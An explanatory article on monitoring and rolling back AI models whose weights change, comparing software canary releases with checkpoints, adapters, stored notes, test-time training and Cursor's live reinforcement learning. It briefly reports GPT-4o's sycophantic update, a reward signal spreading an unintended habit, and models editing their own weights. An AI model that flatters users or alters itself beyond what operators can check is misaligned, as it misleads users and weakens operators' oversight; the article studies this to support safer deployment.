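# Monitoring and rolling back AI models whose weights change in deployment

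## How software is released and reverted, and what differs when the product is a set of weights

Rolling back an AI model means returning its users to an earlier version after a newer one turns out to be faulty. The practice comes from software engineering, where a team releases a change to a few users, watches it, and withdraws it within minutes if it fails. Programmers write ordinary software as text, but the core of an AI model such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in 2024, is a file of numbers, called weights, that a training process sets. Developers replace that file from time to time, and researchers are working on models whose weights keep changing while people use them. How much of the software method carries over depends on whether developers replace the weights or the weights change during use, and on what each step of the method requires.

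### An ordinary release, from build to rollback

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing changes safely, uses the example of a small web service that looks up data such as product prices. A release begins with a build. A programmer edits the source code, colleagues review the edit, and an automatic system turns the code into a runnable program with its own version number. Google wants builds to be reproducible, so the same source code must give the same program whenever it is built. It also prefers builds that contain few changes, because they are easier to withdraw. Automatic tests then check that the program works. If it does, the new version becomes the candidate, which may replace the incumbent, the version currently serving users.

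Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so a team may next try the candidate on real requests without showing users its answers. In this method, called shadow traffic, the system copies each incoming request. The incumbent answers the user, the candidate answers the copy, and engineers can compare the two answers. The comparison can be misleading, for example when both versions share a cache (a store of recent results). The candidate then looks faster than it is because it finds results that the incumbent has just fetched.

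In a canary release, a router sends a small share of requests to the candidate, often 1 to 5 percent according to arc42, an online reference on software quality. Users receive the candidate's answers to those requests, and the incumbent handles the rest. In Google's example, the candidate fails 20 percent of its requests. If it receives 5 percent of the traffic, the failure rate for the whole service is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percent, compared with 20 percent if it received all the traffic. This protects users but also hides the fault, since 1 percent may look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore record errors separately for each version, so they can see the candidate's 20 percent rate next to the incumbent's rate near zero. They also compare the versions over the same hours, because usage varies by time and day regardless of what the team has released.

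They compare health metrics. For a service of this kind, Google recommends the share of requests that end in an error code and the response time, and it advises against using more than about a dozen metrics. Software can monitor such metrics automatically. *Amazon ECS introduces 1-click rollbacks for service deployments* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes automatic detection of programs that fail to start, heavy processor use and slow responses.

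If the metrics hold, the router raises the candidate's share in stages until it serves everyone. Otherwise, the team performs a rollback, in which the router returns all users to the earlier version. Some teams keep two complete copies of the system running, which is called blue/green deployment. Google describes rollback in this setup as "a trivial reversal of the router change". arc42 suggests rehearsing the switch against a target time, such as 60 seconds. Amazon's engineers also test rollback before they release anything. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how they install the candidate on half the servers of a test environment, then on all of them, and then reinstall the old version throughout.

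### What the steps take for granted

Much of this depends on being able to read the change. When operators decide on a rollback, AWS advises them to compare the two releases, including the source code and the versions of any libraries. The comparison shows which lines differ, and a programmer can often tell from those lines which functions the change affects.

Even in software, a fault can be hard to find by reading the change that causes it. In one of AWS's examples, servers signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and a programmer changes a single number to raise the interval to ten. Servers still running the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat their partners as failed and close the connection.

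Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a worse case in March 2026 in Claude Code, its programming tool. Engineers meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and finding the cause took over a week. The weights had not changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out. The fault was in code that could be read, and Anthropic's review tool found it when the company later ran the tool on the same code with a newer model, Opus 4.7, and the surrounding code as context.

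Health metrics work only if faults show up as errors or delays, as when a broken price service returns an error code. When a language model gives a worse answer, the answer still arrives on time and in good grammar, and the server logs a success. *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter on running machine-learning systems, draws the same contrast between traditional software and systems whose behaviour degrades silently.

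In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software and hardware that run Claude made its answers worse, although the model itself stayed the same. The earliest began on August 5, when it sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31, and Anthropic did not deploy a fix until September 4. The company was already using benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company's evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could inspect. Observability is how well engineers can infer a running system's state and faults from what the system records. An AI service can have good observability for crashes but poor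 observability for the quality of its answers.

Rollback assumes that the old build still works, but it may not if the candidate has written data that the old build cannot read. For this reason, *You can't have a rollback button*, an essay by an experienced web developer, calls the button a lie.

### Weights, checkpoints, training and serving

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. In a typical training step, the model produces an output for an example and a formula scores it. The training program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the score, and adjusts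 the weights slightly in that direction. One step can change billions of weights, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. A checkpoint of a model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 54 gigabytes. Developers save many checkpoints during training and choose one to release.

Serving means running the model to answer requests. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes it as a second phase, separate from training, in which the model meets new inputs and the weights guide its responses. Serving usually reads the weights without changing them. It also relies on a good deal of ordinary software to assemble the text that goes into the model, split the calculation among many chips and pick each next word from the probabilities that come out. Two of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025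 were in the word-picking step. So although a checkpoint preserves most of what determines a model's behaviour, an operator may also need the old serving software to restore the old behaviour.

### Three kinds of deployed model

The weights of a frozen model do not change while it serves users. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that such a model is as capable on its last day as on its first. A chat product can appear to learn about its user because it keeps notes in a separate store that the model reads. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, reserves "frozen" for systems that carry nothing over, even from one turn of a conversation to the next. The looser sense, in which only the weights have to stay fixed, is more useful for discussing how to restore weights.

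Most large commercial models are released as a series of frozen versions, each replaced by the next at intervals. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, it trained the model further, tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one candidate and evaluated that. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Systems other than chatbots are updated in a similar way. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that reinforcement learning should continue after release, describes most deployed reinforcement learning systems as "train-then-fix", meaning that they learn nothing in use until their performance degrades enough to force retraining. Goedecke guesses that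 the big laboratories keep training in the background and take new checkpoints from that training, but even if he is right, users only interact with frozen copies.

The remaining kind of model updates while it is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts the usual sequence of training, evaluation and deployment with a loop in which a deployed model updates, drifts and updates again. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's internal state, which includes its weights, as z, and the probability distribution from which it draws its answer to an input x as p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z is fixed, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers for every user. In a learning system each turn changes z according to the input, the answer and any feedback that follows, so the same question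 can have a different distribution a week later. If every user's copy learns separately, two users who ask the same question on the same day may be talking to different models.

The last two kinds differ in whether the operator can test new weights before users see them, not in how often the weights change. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) mentions the possibility of updating a chatbot every hour with fresh knowledge from the internet. If the operator saved each hour's checkpoint and tested it before release, that chatbot would be a model replaced at very short intervals, and the operator could always compare a fixed candidate with a fixed incumbent. A model that updates while serving has no pause for this comparison. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that somebody would ideally test such a model after every update, but they consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and differ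 from user to user.

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model from new experience while trying to keep what it already knew. In the standard research setting, as *Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes it, an experimenter draws new training and test data at each time step, updates the model on the training data, and evaluates it on all the test data so far. The older tests check for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them.

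A model with two weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Suppose the model returns a·x + b·y for the inputs x and y. With a = 1 and b = 1, it correctly returns 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to return 3 for the input (1, 0). Since y is 0 in that example, b doesn't affect the result, and training changes only a, from 1 to 3. The model now returns the right answer for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4. Training on both examples together would instead lead to a = 3 and b = −1, which gives the right answer for both. Developers use this remedy on real models too, mixing old data with new, according to an article in Transformer. The same article says that researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting more than 35 years ago and that it persists in modern language models.

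Opinions differ on how much of the difficulty is engineering. *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter of an O'Reilly textbook on machine-learning systems, calls continual learning largely an infrastructure problem. Goedecke considers the mechanics easy, since an operator need only keep feeding new data into the existing training process. He thinks the hard part is making the model better, because training needs constant human supervision and depends partly on luck. Training on the same data from a different random starting point gives a model with different abilities. The two positions overlap, since the O'Reilly chapter also warns that a fixed test set is not enough for a model that keeps adapting, and that teams have to test updated models on live data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, likewise concludes that learning which changes a model's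 weights requires version control and regression testing, which checks for things the incumbent model did correctly and the candidate does not.

### Are weights harder to roll back than code?

Frozen weights are no harder to roll back than code, if "roll back" means putting the old version back into service. People who build AI products often say otherwise. A 2026 post on the personal blog tianpan.co, for example, is titled *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code*. With frozen weights, the operator keeps the old checkpoint and switches the traffic to it. The checkpoint is bit-for-bit identical each time it is loaded, which a checksum can confirm, and nobody has to rebuild it from source. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist for machine-learning systems, calls for the same tools that a software team has: canary releases, shadow deployments, blue/green deployments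 and a written plan for reverting to the previous model.

GPT-4o went through such a rollback in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The rollback worked, though it was far slower than arc42's 60 seconds. Finding the fault was harder. In OpenAI's account, the tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Only some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

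The common claim makes more sense as three narrower ones, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others: that nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, that nobody can confine the effects of a change or predict which behaviours it will affect, and that restoring the old weights does not undo everything the newer ones caused.

Subtracting one checkpoint from another is easy, but it gives billions of small differences, and no reviewer can tell from them that the newer model flatters people. Recent work suggests that weights are not wholly opaque to a capable editor. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edit 0.016 percent of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to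 48.1 percent. In a separate preprint from the University of Illinois and five other universities, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own. Its best edit gained 6.6 points, but it withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions of the main protocol. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits, so it did not have to judge them from the weights alone. A higher score on mathematics problems also doesn't show what else an edit changed.

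The best-documented case of a change spreading beyond its intended setting comes from OpenAI, whose models mentioned goblins more and more often from late 2025. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the signal had scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above comparable ones without them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. The other third came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only under it. During training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. No failing test pointed to the cause, and OpenAI found it months after the first complaints. This is one company's account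 of a harmless habit, and it shows that engineers can sometimes locate an effect afterwards. But they had no way of knowing beforehand that a reward for one setting would alter the others, whereas in ordinary software a programmer could often have predicted such an effect from the code.

The goblins also persisted after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone understood the problem, and its training data contained many examples with the creatures in them. GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never offered the personality. Text that a faulty version writes can thus reach a later model's training data, and switching traffic back to an earlier version does not remove it. The tianpan.co post is mostly about the lasting effects on users, who may go on trusting the system too much or too little after a rollback, and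 who keep the workarounds they invented for the withdrawn version. Rolling back ordinary software can likewise leave bad data and wary customers behind.

Rollback, normally the easy part, becomes uncertain when a model updates while it serves. An operator can restore earlier weights only if someone saved them, and if each user's copy learns on its own, the operator needs separate saved weights for each copy. Restoring them also discards anything useful the model has learned since. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists rollback, regression testing, forgetting and poisoning by malicious data among the problems that teams need strong answers to before they let a deployed model alter itself routinely.

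## Choosing where a deployed system keeps what it learns

An operator who wants an AI system to learn from use must decide whether to store what it learns in text that the model reads, in a small file of added weights, or in the model's own weights. This choice largely determines whether anyone can later read and remove a single lesson.

Suppose a shop refunds goods for up to 30 days after purchase. A supervisor makes an exception for one customer on day 50, and the shop's support assistant, which runs on a language model, wrongly learns from the case that the limit is 60 days. The shop notices a week later and wants to remove the 60-day rule but keep everything else the assistant has learned.

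| Place of storage | What a person can read | How the shop removes the 60-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or retrieved notes | The rule itself, in words | Edit or delete the text |
| Adapter (a small set of added weights) | The training examples, if the shop kept them | Detach the adapter, along with its other lessons |
| Part of the model's weights | The training examples, and which weights moved | Put back the saved values of those weights |
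| All of the model's weights | The training examples | Restore an earlier checkpoint and train again |
| Temporary weights, changed while answering | The conversation that changed them | Discard them when the conversation ends |

### Instructions and retrieved notes

A language model's answer depends on its weights and on the text it receives, so an operator can change the answer by changing only the text. The system sends standing instructions with every request. Material too long to send every time is stored outside the model. For each request, the system searches this material and adds the relevant passages to the text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The 60-day rule would be a sentence in the instructions or in a stored note. An employee could find and delete that sentence, and the assistant would answer the next request without it.

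Software can also write and revise such text. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen Llama model to forecast commodity prices, exchange rates and search interest. A second model compared the forecasts with what happened and rewrote a guidance text of up to about 1,000 words. The system kept a rewrite only if it did better than the previous version. The guidance cut the forecast error from 1.043 to 0.776, on a scale where repeating the last season's pattern scores about 1. The best specialised forecasting model scored 0.898. An accepted rewrite cost about $2. An engineer could compare two versions line by line, as with source code.

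The Amazon Web Services team also found that nearly all the improvement on unseen data came from the first rewrite. Improvements were two to three times as large on the data the system used to choose between versions as on data it never used, so an operator who relied on the system's own scores would overestimate how much it had learned.

### A support agent that learns without changing its weights

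In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested stored notes on work much like the shop assistant's. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the experiment. They used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves customers played by another language model. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it passes a task if the bank's database ends up in the right state. It attempted the same 97 tasks in four successive rounds.

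The experiment compared three conditions, all with the agent's weights fixed. In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next. In the second condition, after each conversation it learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a note. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The notes took the form "when this happens, do that", and the agent had to search for them in later conversations.

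With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the agent passed 6.4 percent of attempts in the baseline, 10.3 percent when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 percent when it also received corrections. In the first round, when the memory was empty, the three versions passed 6, 5 and 9 tasks, a difference that chance could explain. By the fourth round, the agent with corrections passed 23. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. Most of the benefit came from receiving the right answer. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved in the baseline, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 when it learned only whether it had succeeded.

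These results cover recurring tasks with perfectly accurate feedback, and each condition ran only once. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than store answers, because the simulated customers varied their behaviour and a different model could use the notes, but they did not test new kinds of task. The experiment also did not test wrong corrections like the one that begins the refund example.

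Stored notes can also cause regressions. When Mistral received corrections, it passed only 65 percent of the tasks it had passed in the previous round, compared with 88 percent when it learned from success and failure alone. Some of that is chance, but the team also thinks a rule general enough to be useful will sometimes be wrongly applied to a case that only looks similar. An operator therefore needs to test changes to the notes as well as to the weights.

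Deleting a note may not remove its content from the system. Spark merges notes that repeat each other and derives new ones from groups of related notes, so a 60-day limit might survive in a derived note after an employee deletes the original. The experiment's instructions also barred the agent from contradicting or weakening notes marked as verified rules, with one narrow exception for merging similar cases. If the 60-day rule had entered as a verified correction, later evidence against it would have gone into a separate note and left the rule in place. A person could still find and remove these notes because they are written in words, but the shop would need a record of which notes came from which.

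### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that the operator trains while the main model stays frozen. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a model might have a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, and the layer uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W.

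According to Transformer, an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, and Google lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models. The article adds that adapters work for small updates but not larger ones.

Nobody can read the 60-day rule in A and B, but the shop can look for it by questioning the assistant about refunds, or by checking the training examples if it kept them. Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly, but also removes everything else the adapter learned. To keep those other lessons, the shop has to train a new adapter without the faulty example and test the result. If it kept a separate adapter for refunds, detaching that one would remove fewer lessons. Some operators instead add BA permanently to W, which makes the model simpler to run but produces a different file, so they need to keep an untouched copy of W to restore the original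 model.

### Changing some or all of the model's own weights

*Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) surveys methods that change the model more deeply. The essay was written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in the field. One of these methods, sparse memory layers, updates only the weights relevant to the new information. The shop could see which weights had changed and restore their saved values. But it couldn't read the rule in those weights, and restoring them would disturb any later lesson that had used them.

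This approach also depends on knowing where in the network to write. The papers on ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts in a model, recommend particular places. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) found that new facts could be added most efficiently in other places, and suggests that adding a fact may differ from rewriting one the model already has.

Training all the weights spreads the 60-day rule across billions of numbers that also store the model's other abilities. Aubakirova and Bornstein write that no training operation removes a lesson, and later attempts to train it out may only hide it. They also note that changing a fact often doesn't change what the model infers from it. If the shop trains the assistant to say that the limit is 30 days, the assistant might still tell a customer on day 45 that two weeks remain. The dependable remedy is to restore a checkpoint from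 before the error and repeat the later training without the faulty example.

Several methods are meant to protect the rest of the model during such training. Elastic weight consolidation, which IBM dates to a 2017 DeepMind paper, estimates how much each weight matters to what the model already does. For a weight with old value w, new value w′ and importance F, the method adds a penalty proportional to F(w′ − w)² to the error that training minimizes. Changing an important weight therefore adds a larger penalty than changing an unimportant one by the same amount. Aubakirova and Bornstein consider this method brittle in large models.

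Self-distillation trains a model on its own answers. The operator shows the model an expert's example, lets it answer with the example in view, and then trains it to answer the same way without the example. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2026, and Aubakirova and Bornstein credit it with avoiding catastrophic forgetting. The shop could use it to move a note into the weights once the note had proved reliable. But if the note wrongly gave the limit as 60 days, the model would learn the error too, because the procedure has no independent source of correct answers.

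### In-Cell Learning

Liu and colleagues propose a way to change nearly all of a model's weights with an update that can still be removed, as an adapter can. Many models come in a compressed form that stores each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that it shares with its neighbours. If three adjacent levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, and its position within that interval is lost. Liu and colleagues call the interval a cell, and train only the weight's position inside it.

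With a safety margin of 1 percent of the interval at each end, a weight stored as 0.3 can move by up to 0.049 in either direction. The method sets the weight that answers users to

0.3 + 0.049 × tanh(z),

where training adjusts z, and the function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1. Whatever value z takes, the weight stays inside its cell, and compressing it again with the same scale gives 0.3. The operator keeps the released file as it was and stores the new positions in a second file. For models with 27 to 31 billion weights, the second file takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. If the shop deletes it, the original model returns bit for bit.

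The argument has eight steps. The team proves only one of them, that training with this formula cannot push a weight out of its cell. Six others rest on measurement:

- The cells contain settings at which the model still works well.
- The guarantee holds on real files, provided that the number format is precise enough, which a script can check before training.
- The cells have room for knowledge. The method wrote 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts into published compressed versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models.
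- The model can use what it learns, for example by combining two facts from separate sentences.
- An operator can roughly estimate beforehand how much a file will absorb.
- Compressing the updated model afresh makes room for more learning, at an average cost of 0.8 points on general tests. This produces a new released file.

The last step, repeating the cycle without limit, remains unproven. Each update uses up some of the room in the cells. In the team's tests on models with 1.7 billion weights, each update usually left 78 to 85 percent of the remaining room, and the team estimates that such a file can absorb only 2.3 to 3.4 times what it learned from its first task before it needs compressing again. A model with 8 billion weights learned six tasks in sequence, with fresh compression after every second task and practice on earlier material throughout. It kept at least 92.8 percent of what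 it had first learned on each earlier task, but its score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over one such sequence. A model that has become poor at learning new tasks can therefore still pass every check on its file.

For the shop, the method works best if the 60-day rule is in the latest update. Each update starts from the positions the previous one left, so removing a rule from the second of six updates would mean rebuilding the four that followed. The experiments also taught facts, and the paper mentions changes of behaviour only as a future possibility. Liu and colleagues note that an ordinary adapter also leaves the released file untouched if the operator never merges it. They report that confining an update to the cells reduced the damage to unrelated abilities in all sixteen comparisons where training had gone normally, but made the damage worse where training had already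 failed.

The guarantee covers the file but not the model's behaviour, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the tests of the released model still apply after an update. An auditor who checked only the main file would find it identical to the certified one, even while the assistant was offering refunds for 60 days.

### Temporary updates made while answering

Test-time training changes a model's weights during a conversation. In Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, most of the model stays fixed while a small memory network trains on the text as the model reads it. According to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the memory network turns each piece of text into a key and a value, roughly a cue and what belongs with it, and learns to return the value when it receives the key.

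A memory with a single weight m shows how this works. It returns m times the key, and m starts at 0. For a key of 1 with a value of 1, the squared error is (m − 1)². Its slope at m = 0 is −2, and subtracting a quarter of the slope moves m to 0.5. When the same pair appears again, the slope is −1, so m rises by only 0.25, to 0.75. Surprising text therefore changes the memory more than familiar text does. Titans also lets stored associations decay, using a rule learned in its original training.

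Nested Learning, a later framework by the same researchers, divides a network into parts that update at different rates. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slower ones store lasting information. In one test of Hope, the design built on this idea, the researchers added such parts to an 8-billion-weight Llama model and had it learn Manchu and then Kalamang from material in its input. An ordinary model that only read the material forgot Manchu when Kalamang was introduced. The version with three update rates translated almost as well as when it had learned only one language. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, nevertheless said that the published results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

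If the assistant picks up the 60-day rule from a customer in this way, the operator can discard the temporary weights when the conversation ends, and the next customer gets the released model. This removes the rule completely but doesn't reverse any refund the shop has already paid. An employee who wants to know what the assistant learned has to read the conversation, because the changed weights are as hard to interpret as any others. If the operator saves those weights for the customer's next visit, they become a lasting update for that one user.

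Separate weights for each user also make a system less efficient to run, because a server can normally process many people's requests together only when they use the same weights. Titans changes only its memory network, but almost all of Hope's weights can change in each session. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, so neither design had been tested at the scale of a leading commercial model.

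### Does some knowledge have to be in the weights?

Aubakirova and Bornstein compare a model that depends on stored notes to an infinite filing cabinet. They argue that training forces a model to compress what it reads and so to find general patterns, whereas a system that only looks things up never has to. They add that some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as the texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark on a scan. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position paper from a company that sells model hosting, also favours storing lessons in the weights, but argues that the cost of continual learning rises with a model's generality. Baseten therefore expects specialised models to benefit first.

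*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, takes the opposite view for knowledge that changes often. It argues that a supplier's return policy, an example almost identical to the refund rule, belongs in documents that staff can inspect and give version numbers. New lessons would go into external memory first, and only patterns that proved stable would move into the weights, at long intervals and after regression tests. It also warns that documents can be out of date or contain planted falsehoods, and that attackers have extracted private data from the memories of AI agents. A memory therefore needs rules on who may write to it and when its entries expire.

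The scan example is a good reason to train weights, but a weaker reason to train them while the model is in use. A hospital could collect labelled scans, train a new frozen version and test it before any doctor used it. Live updates are necessary only if the knowledge is hard to put into words and changes faster than the operator can release new versions. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues supports external memory for rules that are easy to write down, such as a refund limit, but it did not involve knowledge that is hard to put into words. The language test with Hope suggests that reading alone has limits. Aubakirova and Bornstein themselves consider it an open empirical question whether original discoveries, such as a new mathematical proof, require a model to update its weights.

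Notes are also useful when developers replace the underlying model often, because a different model can read them, whereas a LoRA adapter fits the model it was trained with. When Mistral Large used the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, its success rate on the banking tasks rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent, and Claude gained 6.6 percentage points from Mistral's notes. However, earlier research found that one model's notes can make another perform worse than it would with none.

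Storing information in the weights is sometimes cheaper, because a model has to process its notes again with every request. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* reports that several start-ups want to move frequently used information into the model for this reason. The same article says that changes to memory and instructions are cheaper to inspect and reverse than changes to the weights.

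### What large developers do in autumn 2026

No large AI developer is known to update the weights of a general-purpose model while it serves the public. The clearest statements of this are from before the autumn. Lawfare wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative systems leave their weights unchanged while answering. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that deployed models do not learn from their users.

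Evidence from the autumn supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Why Do AI Model Releases Keep Coming?*, an article published in Arabic in September, Sullivan (2026) found that Anthropic had released a new flagship model every 26 days so far in the second half of the year, and OpenAI every 51 days. Each was a separate version with its own name and release date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A model that kept retraining itself after release would fit poorly with that sequence, although the sequence does not rule it out.

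Reports of "self-improving" AI can give the impression that deployed models update their own weights. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that companies use the term in several ways, and some apply it whenever AI feeds into the development of models. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research refers to human-supervised work on future models. A company can automate much of that work and still give its users a model with frozen weights.

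Narrower products have gone further. For example, the programming company Cursor replaces the model behind its code-completion feature several times a day. Gradient Flow expects routine weight updates to become common first in this kind of work, where usage is heavy and valuable and feedback is clear.

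## Training on live users: the signal, the schedule and the risks

Cursor sells a code editor and trains two of its models on customers' behaviour. Tab suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. For both, Cursor releases a version, records how people respond, trains the next version on those records and releases it a few hours later. Each version's weights stay fixed while it serves, so the models change only when Cursor replaces them.

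### A score for every suggestion

Tab has the simpler signal, because a programmer either presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or does not. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified case in which the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

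0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. Training towards a higher score therefore teaches the model to show nothing when it is likely to be wrong. Cursor's real formula also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor announced that a model trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

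Each record moves the weights in the direction that makes the recorded suggestion more likely, multiplied by its score. This calculation is correct only if the records come from the version that the operator is training. Researchers call such records on-policy data. Suppose that at one place in a file, the current version suggests line A nine times in ten and line B once. Users reject A, and training shifts the odds until the new version suggests B nine times in ten. The old records contain nine reactions to A for every reaction to B, but the trainer now mostly needs reactions to B. It can count each record of B nine times, but then a few chance reactions determine the update. The old records also still show the fault after training has removed it, so a trainer that keeps using them may push the model away from A even where A is right.

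For this reason, Cursor quickly releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions to it. In September 2025, one round of this took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the method with an open-source editor plug-in, which counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough users, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale, overtaking a 32-billion-weight model from the same family, which scored 6.5. This result supports the training calculation but provides no evidence about learning from people.

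### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is far larger than Tab. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights and began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code, and then with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Training on live use, which the company calls real-time RL, comes after a Composer model is already good enough to release. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the cycle in March 2026:

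1. The editor records how users interact with the current checkpoint, until Cursor has billions of tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards. Cursor keeps the full formula secret, although part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
3. The training program works out how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suite to look for significant regressions.
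5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and begins collecting reactions to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The evaluation suite includes CursorBench, a set of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. A typical task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and has a much shorter description than the tasks in those tests. Cursor also tests how a model handles vague requests and interruptions, and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question.

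The cycle needs so much data because each real request gives only one attempt. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which helps Cursor run its models, said that a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the other two were probably poor, but a single failure with a real user may only mean that the task was hard. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, added that real-time training has to take very large steps and leaves expensive processors idle for long periods.

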